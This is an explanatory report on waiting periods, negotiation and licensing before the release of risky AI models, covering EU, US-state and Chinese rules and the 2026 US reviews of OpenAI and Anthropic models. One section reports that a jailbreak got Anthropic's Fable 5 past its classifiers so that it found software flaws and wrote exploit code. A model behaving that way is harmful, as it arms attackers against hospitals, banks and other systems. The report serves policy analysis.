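# Compulsory negotiation and standstill periods before the release of risky AI systems

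## What a standstill period is, and what AI law requires before release

A standstill period is a fixed time that a company must by law wait after notifying an authority of a plan before carrying it out. Legislatures have long used such periods for mergers, new chemicals and mines. For artificial intelligence the idea is still mostly a proposal, and it would work roughly as follows. A developer finishes a model on 1 March, and its own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. On 3 March the developer sends a regulator the test results and a planned release date. A standstill of 60 days might then begin, during which only the company and the regulator's testers may have the model. The regulator asks the developer to limit access to vetted security firms for the first three months and to filter requests for attack code. The developer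 offers one month of limited access instead. If they agree by the sixtieth day, the developer releases the model on the agreed terms. If they don't, the outcome depends on the statute's rules for disagreements.

### The parts of a standstill rule

Besides the number of days, a standstill statute must define its trigger, which includes both the legal test that makes a model a "covered model" and the act, usually release, that the rule delays. Governments have used the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy for dangerous capability, the more obvious test, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it or even after releasing it, as Belfield argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). This objection to a capability test loses some of its force when a rule applies only at release, since by then the model exists and its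 developer can test it. However, a capability test also gives developers a reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities.

The statute has to list what the notice to the authority must contain, because the standstill period normally starts only once the notice is complete. Authorities can often suspend the period until missing information arrives, or because both sides consent, so a nominal 60 days may last far longer. With AI, a lot of information could be missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on how people prompt them and what tools they attach. The statute must also define what the standstill forbids. It could ban only public release, which would allow a staged release where selected users get the model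 before the public, or it could ban release to those users too.

A standstill becomes a negotiation window when the statute adds a duty to negotiate in good faith. The parties must then meet, answer each other's proposals and give reasons, but neither has to agree. The developer could negotiate with a regulator or, if the legislature chooses, with an affected party, such as hospital operators or software maintainers whose systems the model might help someone attack. Any agreement would set negotiated conditions, which are the limits and safeguards the developer accepts in return for permission to release the model or for the other side not opposing the release.

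The default outcome probably matters most. If the developer may release once the period ends without a decision, the authority has to act before the deadline and the developer can simply wait. If release stays forbidden until there is a decision, the pressure is on the developer instead. An emergency exception might shorten the wait for a model that defenders need at once to repair a flaw attackers are already using, or it might let an authority impose a standstill overnight on a model nobody had thought dangerous. Unless the penalty exceeds the profit from releasing early, a developer in a close race may ignore the procedure and pay the penalty.

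People confuse four legal arrangements when they argue about holding back AI models. The arrangements differ mainly in what a developer may do while officials are still deciding.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | May it release in the meantime? | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification duty | Tell the authority | Yes | Nothing changes |
| Standstill period | Tell the authority and wait | No | The default outcome applies, usually freedom to release |
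| Compulsory negotiation | Tell, wait and bargain in good faith | No | The default outcome applies, and a failure to bargain may itself break the law |
| Licensing | Apply for permission and obtain it | No | Release stays forbidden |

A standstill whose default outcome is prohibition comes close to licensing, since under both the model stays off the market if officials don't respond. Belfield sketches a path from one end of the table to the other, in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval, both for some training runs and for the release of potentially high-risk models, which he calls "release gate regulation". A regulator who found the test results unsatisfactory could then demand more tests, more safeguards or further training before release. A standstill would sit somewhere in the middle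 of that path, because it gives officials time without making their consent a condition of every release.

### Open weights and internal deployment

The value of a waiting period depends on whether a release can be undone. With a hosted model, the parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten a filter overnight or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download them, copy them, run the model unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If a serious danger comes to light a week later, the developer can take down its own copy but can do little about the others.

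The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose writing group works mainly at Chinese universities and institutes, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping the options of rollback and shutdown. A mistaken release of a hosted model can do harm only until someone switches the model off. Once a model's weights are published, its developer can no longer roll back the release or shut the model down, so a regulator's objection to an open-weight model can have its full effect only before the standstill ends.

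Even with a hosted model, an attack in the first hours after launch is irreversible for its victims, and thieves can turn the model into an open one by stealing its weights. Withholding a model also arguably achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), adopts a version of this reasoning. It exempts from its security commitments any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable parameters. Its examples of safety measures include initially limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights.

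A developer can also use a model without releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Its engineers may have the model write the company's code, run experiments or help to build and test its successor. A standstill that begins with notice of release does not restrict any of this. In the example above, the developer could use its attack-writing model inside the company for the whole 60 days, and a longer wait would only extend the period in which no one else had the model. The wait still helps to protect against misuse by strangers, but a rule tied to release comes too late if the model escapes its developer's control or someone steals the model file before launch.

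### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs to this class once its developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets this condition or after it becomes known that it will. According to Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold because they allocate computing power well in advance. Since the largest models take months to train, the Commission may be notified long before release, possibly earlier than a 60-day standstill would require.

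However, Article 52 only requires notification and does not impose a waiting period. A developer may attach arguments that its model does not pose systemic risk after all, and the Commission may reject them, but that exchange concerns how the model is classified, and the developer does not have to delay release for it.

The Code of Practice comes closer to a bar on release. Its signatories promise to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they determine, by applying criteria they write themselves, that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not adhere to the Code must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act.

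What the regulator gets is a Model Report. In it the signatory justifies its decision to proceed, names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and hands over its test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is much the sort of file that an official would want at the start of a standstill. The timing is another matter. The signatories commit in general terms to creating the report before they place a model on the market, but the detailed measure has them give access to it only "by the time" they do so. They may even be up to 15 business days late, provided that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for these models, considers them to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The full test results can therefore reach the regulator about three weeks after the model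 reaches the public. (Good faith here is a condition for leniency over a deadline. It does not oblige anyone to bargain.)

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, obtaining access to models and having them recalled, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, which contains the strongest of these powers, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request safeguards where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce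 the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

This dialogue is the closest thing to a negotiation window in the AI Act. The AI Office may open it but does not have to. The article sets no length for it, and a model already on sale stays on sale while the two sides talk. The article's wording might allow the Commission to request restrictions on the availability of a model that has not yet launched, but the Commission would have to notice the danger and act in time, because nothing holds the release back automatically. The AI Act therefore does not require a developer in the EU to wait before release, or anyone to negotiate. Other European law can slow a launch, notably through prior consultation with data protection authorities under the General Data Protection Regulation.

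### California and New York

In the United States, the statutes aimed at frontier models are state laws, although Executive Order 14409 provides for a 30-day federal review window and bills in Congress would make review before release compulsory. California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the act mainly requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, explain how they define and assess risk thresholds, and report certain safety incidents. The duty tied to release is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish "either before or concurrently with" deployment, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.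 The act requires no waiting period or negotiation with the state, so a company can publish the report and release the model to customers at the same time.

New York nearly went further. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, prohibited deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm," as quoted in the National Law Review. The prohibition set a standard of conduct but no standstill period during which officials could check whether a developer had met it. After negotiating changes with the legislature, Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that produced the final law, in force from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the 2025 article with one that omits the prohibition.

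What remains of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. As in California, the transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a staged release counts as deployment from the first customer. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Internal deployment does not count either, but large developers must send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of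 any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York requires large developers of frontier models to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and contains no test results for an official to assess. A developer that has filed it and paid its share of the office's costs does not have to seek permission for each model, as it would under a licensing system.

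A less conspicuous provision might do more, because it lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company promised in its framework to give the state 30 days' notice before releasing any model above some danger threshold, it would create a self-imposed standstill with some legal force. But the company could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The statute does not require such a promise, and the attorney general cannot compel one. The final RAISE Act, like California's law, requires neither a waiting period nor negotiation before release.

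### China

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where developers in practice wait for officials. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. The Measures refer to older filing rules for recommendation algorithms. Read alone, those rules only impose a duty to notify, since a provider has ten working days after starting the service to submit its filing, and the authority then has 30 working days to register a complete one.

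The Cyberspace Administration of China has nevertheless run a fuller registration procedure for generative services, and providers have generally waited for clearance before opening them to the public. In the terms of the table above, this works as licensing, because a provider that gets no answer cannot launch, and there is no deadline after which it may launch by default. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, not to internal research and use. They regulate the offering of a service, so they fit awkwardly with a developer that only publishes weights. Much of the assessment concerns the content a service generates, rather than dangerous capabilities such as breaking into a power grid. Officials may send an application back, and the provider may change its product and reapply, but neither side has a duty to negotiate.

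## The American 30-day review window and the release of GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the United States began reviewing AI models before release without passing a statute. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. Before the agencies had finished writing rules for this early access, officials asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. The order did not require OpenAI to negotiate or wait, but the company negotiated with the government and agreed to the delay. It released the model to the public 13 days after a small group of selected customers received it.

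### From 90 days to 30

The order followed the April announcement of Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* summarised leaked accounts of a May draft, under which federal agencies would receive new models 90 days before the public. The Pentagon would use the time to secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. Banks and other operators of critical infrastructure might also get early access. CNN reported at the time that some of the AI companies in the talks asked for 14 days instead. A group of Republican politicians wanted stricter rules and wrote to Trump asking for government approval of potentially dangerous systems, which would have meant licensing.

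The right length for a review window depends on what the time is for. Two weeks may be enough to run tests that officials have prepared in advance. It takes longer to use the new model to search a bank's software for flaws, then write and install the patches, and the draft seems intended to allow time for that work too.

Trump was due to sign on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the draft with the version Trump signed privately on 2 June and found two notable differences. The window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce had joined the officials the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had lost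 the larger argument, because the rest of the order had barely changed.

Thirty days is much closer to the companies' 14 than to the original 90. Participation is also voluntary, the 30 days are a maximum, and the period doesn't run up to the public launch.

### What section 3 of the order provides

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with releases. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

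Under clause (a) they had to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. The trigger is therefore a capability test, unlike the computing thresholds in Europe, California and New York, and it measures only cyber ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

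The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets classified criteria, and that outsiders can't comment on the criteria, though they usually can with a federal standard. One advantage of secrecy is that a developer can't easily train a model to score just below a threshold it doesn't know. However, the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the largest companies may learn roughly where the threshold is.

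Clause (b) directed the same agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Third, the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

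The period in the second part ends when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often described it as a review 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the stage between partner access and public release. A developer could give officials a model for 30 days, restrict it to partners for another 30 and launch it on day 60, or it could give officials just one day with the model before partners get it.

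The third part contains section 3's only provision for bargaining over a particular release, and that bargaining is about who gets the model early. The clause doesn't cover safeguards or the date of the public launch. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get help with cyber defence, including access to covered models where appropriate. These institutions are affected parties because attackers could use the same models against them, but the order gives them no say in the talks about release.

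Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3 but doesn't affect their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers ten days later, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls. The order's closing section adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for keeping a model for 45 days instead of 30.

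Unlike a standstill statute, the order contains no ban on release during the review, no default outcome when the period ends and no penalty for going ahead. It is also weaker than a notification duty, because developers need not tell the government anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the agencies had to do the work with existing funds.

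### GPT-5.6 from request to launch

Officials acted before the framework was ready. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request followed conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* gave more details of the memo and relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later and wrote that OpenAI had told the government this staged release was "not our preferred long term model". According to Axios' *Trump administration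 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI announced the limited preview on Friday 26 June and described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves open whether officials approved the partners or merely received a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies had access and that the government had approved their participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, also reported that the government had to clear customers first. Altman's memo, which described officials "approving access customer by customer", supports these reports. So does his X post on the day of the announcement, quoted in a Reuters story that TechCentral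 carried, in which he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and warned against making it permanent, because that would keep the best tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad. It also said that the government knew of its plan to launch broadly soon and supported it unless concerns arose during the extra testing period. This came close to making release the default, although neither side announced a deadline for the testing.

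During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington who stayed to answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. Meanwhile, the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the wider industry, Stan (2026) reported on 2 July in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, citing the Financial Times.

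News of the clearance broke late on Tuesday 7 July, though most reports are dated 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited one source, who said the administration had approved the release. CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* says that Reuters could not immediately verify the story and that neither the company nor the government immediately responded. OpenAI's actions fit the report. That same night it announced a public launch for Thursday, and on 9 July Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release.

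### What the two sides bargained over

Neither side had a legal duty to negotiate, so there is no official record of offers and replies. The memo, public statements and press reports still indicate roughly what was at stake.

| Subject | What officials wanted | What OpenAI wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | A small group with government approval | An open launch | About 20 companies at first |
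| Length of the preview | Time for more testing, with no published limit | A couple of weeks | 13 days |
| Testing | Further tests before a broad release | Testing, followed by general availability | CAISI tests, with OpenAI's experts on hand in Washington |
| Future releases | A voluntary framework under the June order | A repeatable process, without approval of each customer | Left to the framework due in August |

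OpenAI gave up 13 days of open sales and some control over who its first customers were. In return, it got the government's conditional support for a broad launch before the tests were finished, and the launch came at about the time Altman had told staff to expect it. It also kept its place in the talks on the framework. Officials got more time with the model and a say in who used it first, and they showed that a leading developer would delay a launch when asked.

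The delay's effect on safety is less clear. The Reuters account of the clearance mentions additional testing and meetings but no condition on the broad launch. If the tests led OpenAI to change the model or its safeguards, that has not been made public. The first customers may have used the preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which was the June order's aim for trusted partners. However, OpenAI did not name these customers, so outsiders can't check whether they included any hospitals or power companies.

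The preview lasted 13 days, one day less than some companies had proposed in May. This comparison makes the companies' proposal look slightly better than it should, because the whole review was longer than the preview. OpenAI had already shown officials the models' capabilities before 26 June.

### The framework that the White House kept secret

Just before the August deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as open questions how the review would run, which models counted as frontier models and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The White House declared the framework finished on 3 August but did not publish it. An official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

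The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is unclassified but not public. According to tportal's Croatian news report *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the White House would publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and the official added that the administration was working with considerably more companies than those three. On 4 August, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta reportedly joined them at a White House meeting on the process.

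The public knows about the contents mainly from leaks. The best-supported detail is that the review applies only to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Axios both reported the exemption for open models. AFP, in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, gave the likely reason as competition with China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights.

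The exemption for open-weight models makes commercial sense, but a waiting period would be most useful for these releases because they cannot be undone. The exemption would matter little if open models stayed well behind closed ones in hacking ability, but much more if they caught up. An American developer could also avoid review by publishing its weights, though few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a 30-day wait.

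According to a second leaked detail, which The Blaze (2026) included in its summary of Axios' reporting, models under review are kept in secure environments, and the developer's own employees face limits on using them for the 30 days. This would be more surprising, because a standstill tied to release doesn't normally restrict internal deployment. The detail needs caution because it is second-hand and the same article describes the framework itself as classified, contrary to what the White House official said.

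Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. A large developer that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a start-up with a capable closed model has to guess what they are. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, raised a different objection. According to AFP, he complained that the country still lacked a predictable process based in statute, and that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

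### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn accord

The public could follow the argument in June through leaks and Altman's complaints, but it has learned much less about how officials handled OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP, a month after the White House declared the framework finished. A week later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So outsiders can hardly judge what part the review played in the release, including whether officials asked for changes to the model and whether the staged release was their idea or OpenAI's.

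Federal policy then moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the accord as a turn away from the June scheme, since Trump described the accord as "self-policing". On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days.

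The follow-up to the accord has concerned the companies' own controls. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their boards should also have a compliance review committee by then. These commitments do not include a waiting period before release. The accord doesn't repeal the June order, so by December 2026 a developer of a closed model could be subject to promises about both internal controls and early access, neither of which is backed by statute.

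### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The sharpest criticism comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration's steps together let it decide which standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. His main evidence is that OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" request to restrict its models two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's off the market on 12 June. A company that has just seen a rival cut off from its customers will not treat such a request as optional.

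The White House maintains that the scheme is voluntary, with companies deciding when to release their models and the government only offering to test them first. The June order rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance, and the official who announced the finished framework in August again called it voluntary. This is an accurate description of the order, which OpenAI would not have breached by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

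Conner's account of what OpenAI did is more convincing. The company wanted an open launch, gave it up at the government's request, and released the model to the public only after the reported go-ahead. His claim that fear of export controls drove the decision is reasonable, but it is an inference. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including a wish to shape the framework, and Altman did not object to the testing itself.

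For GPT-5.6, the arrangement worked more like a short standstill with negotiated conditions on early access than like licensing. OpenAI accepted this partly because it had seen what officials could do under other laws. A licensing requirement would have kept the model off the market until officials approved it, whereas nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the government had not responded in July. Officials had supported a broad launch from the start unless the tests raised concerns.

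In another respect, a developer may be worse off than under a licence. A licensing statute would normally provide public criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections. Conner worries that an administration could use its discretion to favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content in return for permission to release it, though he doesn't claim that either has happened. He also accepts that the executive may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possible congressional override.

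## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, away from foreign nationals. The models had been out for three days. Within about five hours of the order, Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. The order had no end date, and Fable 5 stayed off the market while the company and the government negotiated. These negotiations took place after launch and under an emergency power, whereas a standstill period puts them before launch.

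### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A "jailbreak" is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards.

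According to accounts from Anthropic's side of the dispute, the government knew that the launch was coming. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the date several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company went further, saying that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

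Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

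Accounts of that Friday differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An administration official said the government had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote in a post quoted by the Miami Herald that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and did not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

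### The legal power and its reach

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. As Alan Rozenshtein explained in Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new rule would need. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to stop the public from using an AI model.

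The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign person, "wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking users abroad. It would have had to check the nationality of every user, including its own employees, which it could not do reliably in real time. With the order already in force, it closed the service to Americans too.

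News reports disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which saw the same letter, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Most likely, he named a type of risk without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

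*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, identifies two weaknesses in the order. First, the regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Second, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who uses a hosted model receives answers without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of those answers, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But the essay points out that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

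Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The government withdrew the controls before any court settled the point.

### Eighteen days of bargaining

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

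An order lasting "until further notice" put most of the pressure on Anthropic, which had recently filed for a stock market listing and had competitors ready to take its customers. In the terms of a standstill statute, the default was prohibition, and the government had no deadline. Officials also faced some pressure from allied governments, which were complaining, and from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who had asked them on Sunday to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem before the order, and which criteria he would use to lift it. Six days into the suspension, the government had still not published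 a test that Anthropic could pass to have its models restored.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, since officials could vet a hundred institutions but not the public.

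| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement lifted for listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back for customers worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) and other sources put the suspension at 18 days, counting to the evening of 30 June, when the government withdrew the controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the nineteenth day after the order. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

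### What Anthropic changed and promised

The only technical change Anthropic has described is a new classifier. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. This falls well short of a safeguard nobody can bypass, and Anthropic still expects people to find other jailbreaks. Officials apparently settled for a fix to the known fault and promises about future conduct.

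Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three promises by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

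Anthropic says it promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its staff on hand during testing. It says it also offered computing power for government research and quick warnings of significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much of it was a condition of getting the models back.

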